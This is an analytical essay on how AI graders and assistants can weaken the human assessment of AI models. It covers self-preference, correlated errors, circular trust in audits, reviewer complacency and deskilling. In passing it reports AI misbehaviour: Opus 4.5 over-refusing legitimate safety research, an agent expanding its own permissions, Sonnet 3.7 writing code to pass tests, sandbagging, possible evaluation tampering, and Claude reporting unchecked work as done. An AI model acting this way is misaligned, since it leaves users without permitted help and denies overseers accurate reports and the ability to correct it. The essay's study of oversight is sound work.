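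Data and colleagues best protect an assessor from being swayed by an AI's draft when the data can settle the question, such as whether the count was three transcripts or thirty. They help less with whether three transcripts make a risk "low" or "very low". Careful people could defend either word, so an assessor who finds one already in the draft has little reason to change it.

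## Shared errors and circular trust

Any AI assistant can narrow an assessor's search or supply a draft's wording. An assistant that is also the assessed model, or a close relative of it, may also introduce *shared errors*, which are mistakes that two models, or a model and its grader, tend to make on the same cases. In the invented honesty evaluation, the grader model passed 120 answers that claimed the job was complete and mentioned placeholder data only near the end. A grader that writes such answers itself is especially likely to pass them.

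Shared errors also weaken staff's grounds for trusting a model. If they use the model to help check itself, a clean result may only mean that it missed its own faults.

The experiments below tested AI models and had no human participants. They show which faults a grader misses, but not how assessors respond to a grader that misses them.

### Graders and their own work

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. All three favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the versions that recognised it better also favoured it more.

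A model might choose its own wrong answer because it favours its own answers or because it can't tell that this one is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies, including the one on summaries, with a control that distinguishes these explanations. It took questions where the grader's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how often the grader still chose it over a better one. It then replaced the grader's answer with an equally poor one from another model and repeated the measurement.

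On average, this control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance. One small Qwen model chose its own wrong answers to reading questions 30 per cent of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Some favouritism remained. On one set of open-ended tasks, the largest Qwen 2.5 model favoured its own inferior answers by 12 percentage points, while the three smallest showed no favouritism.

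The finding largely rules out favouritism by graders, but it doesn't help an assessor who needs to find faults. A grader that can't tell a wrong answer from a right one will pass the assessed model's mistakes even if it doesn't favour that model. Hiding which model wrote an answer won't fix this, but using a grader with different weaknesses might.

The layout of a conversation can also make a grader more lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes, which appeared either in a new conversation as material from the user or as something the model had just done. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own, especially when they really had produced it.

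On one coding test, when the model rated code changes in a new conversation, a working change scored higher than a failing one with probability 0.99. The probability fell to 0.92 when the model rated its work later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. An engineer who asks an assistant to check its own repair to the test code should therefore start a new conversation. That would remove this particular bias, but the assistant could still fail to recognise a mistake.

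Anthropic has tested its own graders for self-preference. For the Opus 4.6 system card, it asked Claude models to score transcripts from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour. Some transcripts contained unacceptable actions, such as an AI agent expanding its own permissions. Anthropic told the graders in some prompts that Claude had produced the transcript, and in others that another company's model had. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, but for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points.

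That result is reassuring about labels. But all the transcripts came from a model that was not among those tested, so, as Anthropic acknowledged, the test could not show whether a grader recognises its own work without being told. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote an action did not by itself produce the bias they measured. A grader could therefore do well on Anthropic's test and still be too lenient on work it had just done.

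Anthropic has kept testing for self-preference. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists this evaluation, along with evaluation awareness, under the reliability of its alignment assessment.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using another model as the grader avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but the two models may still be wrong about the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

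When models were wrong, the more accurate ones agreed with each other more often. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points to this agreement on the first leaderboard, after controlling for accuracy, and about 7 on the second, after controlling for accuracy and design. If this holds for newer models, a developer that uses a competitor's model as a grader gains some independence, but less than it might hope.

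Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, but probably not why models from the same company agree more.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using other models' answers in place of the answer key. A grader then counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often more so for models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An older model that grades its successor may therefore mark correct answers as wrong on questions the older model got wrong.

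To compare models fairly, researchers have to allow for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. A standard measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, of the questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 would mean their mistakes were independent, and 1 would mean they made mistakes on exactly the same questions.

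*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement. Without an answer key, nine models graded 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

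These studies used exam questions and models that are now old. Deciding whether an agent misled its user is a different task, with no answer key. The results make shared errors likely in safety grading too, but don't measure how common they are.

### Graders and the models they helped train

A developer's older models can also influence newer ones through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained small models on the answers. The three large models later graded the small ones. The researchers measured how much more often a small model won when graded by the model that had supplied its training data. A score of 20 per cent could mean that this grader gave the small model a win rate of 60 per cent and an unrelated grader gave it 40 per cent.

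With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the bias became weaker as the relationship became more distant:

| Who supplied the training data | Bias score |
|---|---|
| The grader itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close sibling of the grader | 8.9% |
| A model from another generation of the grader's family | 2.8% |

There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the effect isn't universal. It also didn't seem to depend on recognition. The graders identified models trained on their own answers at about the rate expected by chance, but a simple text classifier could tell the small models apart 82 per cent of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the bias between GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model. A test like Anthropic's, which changes only the label, would not detect a preference for a familiar style.

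Anthropic's February sabotage report describes a similar relationship. Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models early in Opus 4.6's training, and later used Opus 4.5 and older models to conduct or score parts of the alignment audit. If some of the transcripts came from the models used in the audit, those models may have been assessing habits they had helped to pass on.

The effect on Opus 4.6 was probably much smaller than in the experiment, where the small models learned from the graders' answers alone. The bias grew with the share of these answers in the training data and was strongest in the smallest models. But it was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics, and judging whether a message is honest enough is fairly subjective.

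### A good average can hide the gap

An invented example shows how shared errors could affect an assessor and an assistant working together. Suppose an assessor who has already seen the assistant's analysis finds about 8.6 per cent of the faults the assistant missed. That figure follows from Siddique's illustrative values for the competence shadow, and all the other rates in the example are invented too.

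An assistant related to the assessed model catches 90 per cent of ordinary faults. The assessor then finds 8.6 per cent of the rest, so together they find 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.086, or about 91 per cent. But the assistant catches only 30 per cent of the faults it shares with the assessed model. The assessor again finds 8.6 per cent of the rest, so together they find 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.086, or about 36 per cent.

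Suppose the model has 100 faults, of which only five are shared. An unrelated, less capable assistant catches 80 per cent of the shared faults and 80 per cent of the others.

| Faults found by assessor and assistant together | With the related assistant | With the unrelated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary faults | 86.3 | 77.6 |
| 5 shared faults | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| All 100 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

A developer that compares the two by their averages will choose the related assistant, which misses about three of the five shared faults instead of one. That choice is reasonable if all faults are equally harmful, but poor if one of those three is the most serious fault in the model.

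Measuring an assistant's average success at finding faults could make shared errors harder to see. A developer would probably test its assistants on faults it had found in earlier models. If related assistants helped find those faults, the test set will contain too few of the faults that related models share, and a related assistant will look better than it is.

### A gauge checked against itself

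Philosophers have long debated whether a source can provide evidence of its own reliability. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) discusses arguments for a source's reliability whose premises a person could be justified in believing only by already relying on that source. For example, someone who argues that eyesight is reliable because past observations were correct has to use eyesight to check those observations. Such arguments differ from ordinary circular reasoning because the conclusion need not appear among the premises.

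Jonathan Vogel gave an example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. When it reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, so the gauge must be right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. But she has never checked the tank any other way, and a gauge stuck on full would have given her an equally perfect record.

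Stewart Cohen described a related problem in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002). A father and son are looking at a red table in a shop, and the son worries that it may be a white table under red light. The father replies that it looks red, so it is red, so it can't be a white table under red light. Cohen's point was that this is too easy, because how the table looks can't rule out that its appearance is misleading.

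Alston thought such an argument can justify its conclusion despite being circular if the source really is reliable, because beliefs based on a reliable source can be justified. But in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), he accepted that these arguments don't help people distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, which is what an assessor needs to do. Some circularity may be unavoidable for eyesight, because people can't check their senses without using them, but staff who use a grader model can have a person read the transcripts.

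### The case for trusting the graders

Anthropic gave its reasons for trusting the models that conducted and scored its audits of Opus 4.6 in an appendix to the February report. The argument, with details from elsewhere in the report, is roughly this:

1. Staff spent "dozens of hours" reviewing the graders' outputs.
2. They did not see many important faults that the graders had missed, or any sign of tampering with scores.
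3. Opus 4.5, the main grader, had behaved as expected in real use.
4. The graders' results are therefore trustworthy enough to use.

Anthropic said it mainly trusted the human review, which is the right priority. Someone who reads a transcript and decides whether the model behaved badly is checking the behavior directly, without using the grader's output as evidence.

The faults people can find in the review depend on which transcripts they read. In key settings, staff chose "a substantial minority" by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't depend on model scores, so model scores may have influenced which others they chose. People can still find bad scores by reading those other transcripts, but they are less useful for finding faults that the grader missed.

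Suppose staff read 600 transcripts, 240 of them chosen without using model scores. If the grader wrongly passed one transcript in 100, there would be a 91 per cent chance that those 240 included at least one such error. At one in 1,000, the chance would be only 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a review of this size can generally rule out common grading errors and not rare ones. The actual review was also uneven in its coverage. For SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed, staff read only a handful of the transcripts that a model had graded.

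Opus 4.5's record in deployment is weaker support, partly because Claude models helped compile it. An Opus 4.5 monitor checked samples of employees' work with Claude Code and flagged about 10,000 items a week. Sonnet 4.5 filtered out likely false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher then reviewed the summaries and about 20 transcripts. If Opus 4.5 misses a certain kind of fault, its record will look better than it should.

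Employees, customers and outside researchers also report problems, so the trust isn't entirely circular. Anthropic also tested the monitor on staged cases with known answers. The monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 attacks in one set and at least 98 per cent in two smaller ones. Anthropic did not test the Sonnet 4.5 filter this way, although that filter helps determine what the researcher sees.

Good behaviour in deployment makes it less likely that Opus 4.5 tampered with the evaluations, which is what Anthropic cited that behaviour to show. But even a perfect record wouldn't show that Opus 4.5 is good at spotting faults in transcripts, especially faults it shares with Opus 4.6.

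### The case for using Opus 4.6 on its own evaluations

The argument in the Opus 4.6 system card is more circular. Anthropic gave two reasons for not worrying about the model's work on its own evaluations, and one was that testing had found no dangerous goals.

That finding resembles the father's answer about the red table, because a clean result can't show that the tests were working. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a mistaken repair left the tests unable to detect dangerous goals, and a 5 per cent chance that the model has dangerous goals. Working tests would detect such goals nine times in ten.

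If the tests work, the chance of a clean result is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 95.5 per cent. If they don't, it is 100 per cent. After a clean result, the chance that the tests are broken is therefore:

0.10 × 1 ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.955) ≈ 0.104

The clean result slightly raises the chance that the tests are broken, from 10 to 10.4 per cent. It is still useful evidence about the model, because it lowers the chance of dangerous goals from 5 to about 1 per cent. If the chance of broken tests had started at 50 per cent, the chance of dangerous goals would have fallen only to 2.8 per cent. Assessors therefore need separate evidence that the tests work to know how much to trust a clean result. This also applies if a model damaged the tests on purpose.

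Anthropic's other reason was its prior expectation that training like Opus 4.6's is unlikely to produce dangerous goals. The support for that expectation is mostly not circular, because it doesn't depend on the Opus 4.6 tests having worked. The expectation probably supports Anthropic's conclusion more strongly than the clean test result does.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that good experience with one counted as evidence about the other. But the more similar the two models are, the less independent Opus 4.5 is as a grader of Opus 4.6.

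### Checks from outside the circle

Using earlier models as graders solves only part of the problem. Opus 4.6 was not scoring its own audit, and the experiment on training data suggests that a less closely related model is less biased. But there must also be grounds for trusting Opus 4.5. If those grounds came from a still older Claude model, that model would need grounds for trust too, so the chain has to end with a check that doesn't depend on a related model.

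One such check is to hide known faults in a model and see whether the audit finds them. Anthropic has done this several times. In one exercise, researchers used instructions to give an older Sonnet model 10 odd behaviours, and the company's automated audit found 7 of them without human help. In another, the audit rated all four models that researchers had trained to misbehave as less aligned than their normal counterparts.

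These exercises reduce circular trust more than a good record in deployment does, because people knew the right answers in advance. Anthropic acknowledged that the exercises used weaker models than Opus 4.6 and that it had not repeated all of them with its newest tools. One of the three behaviours that the audit missed was a tendency to hold back on research tasks, which could be mistaken for limited ability. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, so they are unlikely to include one that both they and the graders regard as normal behaviour.

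Outside testers are more likely to find that kind of fault. Before the release of Opus 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. Anthropic had not identified the problem, and none of its employees had reported it as an obstacle to their work. After the institute pointed it out, Anthropic reproduced the refusals and built a test for them. On that test, the refusal rate fell from around 60 per cent for the Claude 4.5 models to 14 per cent for Opus 4.6.

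## How long use changes trust and skill

Anthropic's employees had worked with Opus 4.5 before its release without reporting the refusals that the UK AI Security Institute found, perhaps because ordinary work rarely triggered them. People who use a model for months learn a great deal about it, but mostly about how it does their kind of work. They also tend to stop checking what has always turned out fine, and they get less practice at anything the model now does for them.

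Some of the evidence on trust comes from Anthropic's staff, though rarely from assessors as a group. The evidence on skill comes from doctors and programmers.

### What a clean record can show

Anthropic counts everyday use as monitoring. In the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says employees routinely flag surprising behaviour with a thumbs-down button in the app or in internal chat channels. A new model usually spends several days or weeks in limited internal use before it becomes the default.

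The company also argues that people had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors so widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, that if a model had consistently pursued bad goals, there would probably have been some warning sign, and nobody had seen one. It considers Opus 4.6 unlikely to have such goals either, because its training resembled that of Opus 4.5 and it was not dramatically more capable.

Anthropic noted that this argument depends on having a similar predecessor, and on people who could see what that predecessor was doing and actively looked for trouble. A model might also do nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught, but Anthropic thought this very unlikely to happen without earlier, clumsier failures that would have exposed it.

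Daily use provides evidence that tests can't easily replace. Staff give the model real work, such as fixing a broken build, which avoids the problem that a model may recognise a test. Ordinary work also produces situations that no test designer thought of. Daily use and testing have mostly agreed so far. The lesser problems that Anthropic saw after releasing its models, such as Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code to pass particular tests, had generally shown up in testing too.

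How much a clean record shows depends on how often people would have noticed a problem. Suppose a fault occurs with probability p each time somebody uses the model, and staff notice and report a share d of its occurrences. The chance of hearing nothing in n uses is:

P(no reports) = (1 − p × d)ⁿ

If nobody has reported a fault after n uses, staff can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate per use, p, is below 3 ÷ (n × d), where d is the chance that they notice an occurrence. After 30,000 uses without a report, staff who notice every occurrence can put the rate below 1 in 10,000, but staff who notice one in fifty can only put it below 1 in 200. If a fault looks like good work, such as a plausible but badly chosen set of transcripts, staff may almost never notice it, and then no practical amount of use will show that the fault is rare.

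Nobody knows d for Anthropic's staff. The company said it had made only a modest effort to evaluate how reliable their reports were, and was not confident that every important kind of problem would be reported. It also said that people are especially inclined to report issues in their first few days with a new model. Reports may fall off after that because the oddities people notice have already been reported. But if people pay less attention after the first week, a later month without reports is less reassuring than it seems.

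### Approving what is nearly always harmless

The same report has the clearest evidence that people check an AI system's work less carefully as they get used to it. Claude Code usually shows users any command that isn't on their approved list before running it. Anthropic found that this review was weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant to the task. It thought the likely reason was that people stop being careful because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

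This finding covers employees in general. Assessors use the same tool, but Anthropic gave no separate figure for them and did not say how it measured the weakness.

An employee can easily defend a decision to stop reading the AI system's commands closely. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful and reading a command properly takes ten seconds. Finding each harmful command would then take almost 28 hours of reading on average. Most people would sensibly stop, and the company would lose a safeguard that no one had decided to remove.

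People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are trying. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Looking for a tool in a picture is very different from reading a model's code, but both involve checking many things that are nearly always fine.

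Anthropic had other protections. Employees still often skimmed the commands, and people reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases. But Anthropic noted that research code enters those codebases less consistently than infrastructure code, so an assessor's one-off script for analysing results could miss that review. The company also expected monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, and assessors ask for that kind of help.

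Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), gives some idea of how reliance on AI grows. It drew on an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and records of Claude Code use. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. In the usage records, the longest run of actions Claude typically took without human input doubled over six months, from about 10 to about 20, while the number of times a person stepped in during a task fell by a third.

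Interviewees described starting with easy, checkable jobs and gradually handing over harder ones. One compared this to using a map app, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. The change could be sensible, since it is reasonable to give better models more freedom. The comparison should still worry an assessor, because someone who follows the app to work every day has stopped checking for a better route.

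### How auditors handle long relationships

Accountants have had rules about this for decades. In its international code of ethics, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) lists several threats to an accountant's judgment. The *familiarity threat* is that a long or close relationship with a client will make an accountant too sympathetic to the client's interests or too accepting of its work. The *self-review threat* is that accountants won't properly evaluate their own or a colleague's earlier judgment when their current work relies on it.

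Neither threat requires dishonesty. The code's premise is that decent people in these positions will judge badly often enough to need safeguards. For listed companies and other businesses of public interest, the lead audit partner must normally leave the audit after seven years and stay off it for five.

The familiarity and self-review threats described in auditing have counterparts in an assessor's work. An engineer who has accepted an assistant's code for a year may become too accepting of it. The same engineer may also have built an evaluation partly from the assistant's suggestions and later have to judge whether its result is sound. When the assistant is also the model being assessed, the engineer's position is more unusual than an auditor's, as if the company's bookkeeper also worked as the auditor's assistant.

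Research on whether long audit relationships do harm is mixed, and much of it contradicts what the code would suggest. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies that US regulators had cited for fraudulent accounts with companies they hadn't. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, when the auditor doesn't yet know where to look, and they found no increase in long relationships.

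The evidence on individual partners is less reassuring. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that, among auditors of Australian companies, partners who had audited the same client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. However, one of the study's other measures of audit quality showed no decline.

A Chinese study comes closest to testing rotation itself. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) examined how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. New partners apparently find more to correct, and so do departing partners who know that someone new will take over.

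For assessors, this favours changing who checks the work over discarding an assistant that staff understand. Someone who has used a model for months knows that it overstates how thoroughly it has tested things, which a newcomer would not know. The comparison with auditing is limited because clients pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient unrelated to familiarity, and because audit relationships last for years, while a new Claude model arrives every few months. Staff can still carry their trust from one model to the next, and Anthropic roughly recommends this in its argument from earlier models.

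### A formal finding that rested on impressions

Staff trust matters most when it helps settle a formal question, such as whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic answered that question mainly from qualitative impressions and its survey of 16 technical staff.

Choosing whom to survey was difficult because heavy users know the model well but may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use it have more typical work but less informed opinions. Earlier surveys went to heavy users, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles.

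Eleven of the 16 said the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher in their field, even after three months of improvements to the software around it. Three said it was likely with those improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five directly and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

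Anthropic had reason to follow up, because several of the five had given answers that seemed to conflict, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. But it contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it.

In an invented example, four of 16 employees believe the model could do the job and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people therefore say yes, three of them by mistake. If the company follows up with only those six, the three mistaken ones correct themselves and the count falls to three. The true figure is four, because one person who believes the model could do the job ticked "unlikely" by mistake and was never contacted.

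METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey after Anthropic used it again in its February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this.

Its main criticism was that the most reassuring answer offered on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 per cent, they could all have ticked that answer, and the company would have reported a unanimous no.

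METR also thought the survey's wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities. Staff read in an opening line that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the follow-up messages might have the same effect, since people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges.

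One of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

METR made several recommendations for future surveys:

- let people give any percentage, or add an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)"
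- ask more people, and say what access each had to the model and for how long
- use neutral wording, without hinting at the expected answer
- collect other evidence too, such as how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much the company spends on different inputs to research.

The request to say how long people had used the model is relevant because METR was especially doubtful that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had spent little time with. Readers who know how long each respondent had used the model can at least see whether newer and more experienced users disagree.

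METR based its own conclusion partly on its tests of the model and partly on the public's months of using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR therefore also relied on a lack of reported problems, but this public record does not depend on Anthropic's staff reporting what they see.

### What Anthropic did next

In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it could after three months' work on the surrounding software. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time, but wrote that it suspected such conversations would have lowered the numbers.

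The survey mattered less in April than it had in February. The main reason for the April finding was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. The Responsible Scaling Officer based this judgment on talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic called it an informed decision but conceded that its basis was hard to show to anyone else, since the model did very well on every task precise enough to serve as a formal test.

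Anthropic described the survey results as consistent with the model not being a replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but thought this was the wrong question. To show that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, Anthropic would need results that would be hard to explain if it had, and the survey didn't provide them, since five of the 18 people took the possibility seriously.

By June, daily use was the most significant factor in the finding on Mythos 5. To give readers something they could examine, Anthropic chose and published some of the failures that Claude had identified in a sample of 886 uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of those uses, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't.

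Using Claude here is less worrying than using it in an honesty test. If Claude overlooked some failures, Mythos 5 would look more capable than it was, which is the safer mistake when the question is whether it is too capable. A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison with human researchers, who also state guesses as facts. Anthropic gave no count of how often they do so in 886 pieces of work. It partly addressed this by asking Claude to look for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make.

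Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report described signs of acceleration in automated research. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as less confident than before that it had not reached the threshold, which by then was a doubling of the pace of progress. In September Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below the ability of its researchers and engineers. METR's own testing was consistent with this, though in November METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold.

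Staff impressions are still useful, because people who work with a model all day notice weaknesses that formal tests miss. Once a model passes every test, there may be little other evidence. But these impressions depend partly on how staff have come to use the model. An engineer who learned in the spring that it couldn't manage a week-long project may not give it another one in the summer.

### Misjudging what the help is worth

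METR's doubts about surveys came partly from its own experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 professional programmers who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

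They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. After finishing, they estimated that the saving was 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

The slowdown is out of date, because the programmers mostly used models from early 2025, which today's models far surpass. The misjudgment is more likely to last, because it concerns people rather than models. Each programmer had done about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and the experience hardly changed their minds. An assistant can make work feel easier without making it faster. It could also make an evaluation feel more thorough than it is, though nobody has tested that with assessors.

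METR had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because the tasks where AI was most useful were the most likely to be missing from the comparison. Some developers wouldn't take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who did, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part.

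A developer that wanted to know how AI help changes its assessors' judgments would face the same difficulty, since it would need some assessments made without AI for comparison. As staff rely on an assistant for longer, fewer will agree to work without one, and their unaided work will become less like the work they did before they had it.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill by using AI comes from four hospitals and clinics in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

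The researchers compared those unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before its arrival and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of about a fifth in three months. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have hurried. The examinations with AI hint at this. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, more than in the unaided examinations of the same period but less than before the system arrived. The results fit a real loss of skill, but a heavier workload could explain some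 or all of them.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They all knew Python but were new to Trio. Half could use an AI assistant during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without one.

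The group with AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the group without it 67 per cent. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (working out why code fails). The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

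Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole job, or had the assistant fix each error for them, mostly scored below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked questions about the code it had written, scored 65 per cent or more. These groups were very small, some with only two to four people, and people chose how to use the assistant, so stronger learners may have asked better questions. The trial lasted about an hour, and a person who uses a library for months may catch up.

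According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 27 per cent of the work Anthropic's engineers did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done, but some feared losing depth in their skills. Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so most of it still needed a person who could judge the result. The study relied on people's own accounts and didn't test their skills.

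Loss of skill may be hard to see while people still have the assistant. Siddique's formula for the competence shadow shows why. If a person's own ability fell by a fifth, the same share as in the Polish study, and Siddique's other illustrative values stayed the same, the share of problems they find working alone would fall from 85 to 68 per cent. The share they find when reviewing an AI's draft on a shorter schedule would fall only from 68.0 to 67.4 per cent.

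A manager who watched only the everyday results would see almost no change, and the comparison between the two ways of working would even shift in the AI's favour. Before, the AI had to find about 84 per cent of the problems by itself for its draft to be worth using. Afterwards, about 66 per cent would be enough, although the AI had not improved. Reliance can therefore come to look justified because it has weakened the alternative.

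### Which skills an assessor can afford to lose

People have long let machines take over skills, often rightly. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures quickly by hand, and their accounts are more accurate because machines do the adding. An assessor who forgets how to write a plotting script loses nothing important if the assistant writes good ones, and could spend the time saved reading transcripts.

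Losing a skill to a tool isn't always a problem. Calculators give the right answer practically every time, and people who have forgotten long division can still tell that 19 times 21 isn't 4,000, so they can catch the most likely mistake, pressing the wrong key. An assessor can likewise give up a skill if errors would be obvious without it, as with a script that won't run or a chart with the wrong labels. Assessors still need to know how to sample transcripts, because a badly chosen sample isn't obvious.

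The failures Anthropic has published show what it takes to notice them. In one of the June examples, an engineer asked Claude to watch a software release. Claude reported "no error signal at all" because it was searching for one kind of error while 77,000 of another kind piled up. Later it said a third error was part of the same incident. The engineer replied that this was a weird thing to get and asked whether Claude was sure. The alert for that error had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live, so the change could not have caused it.

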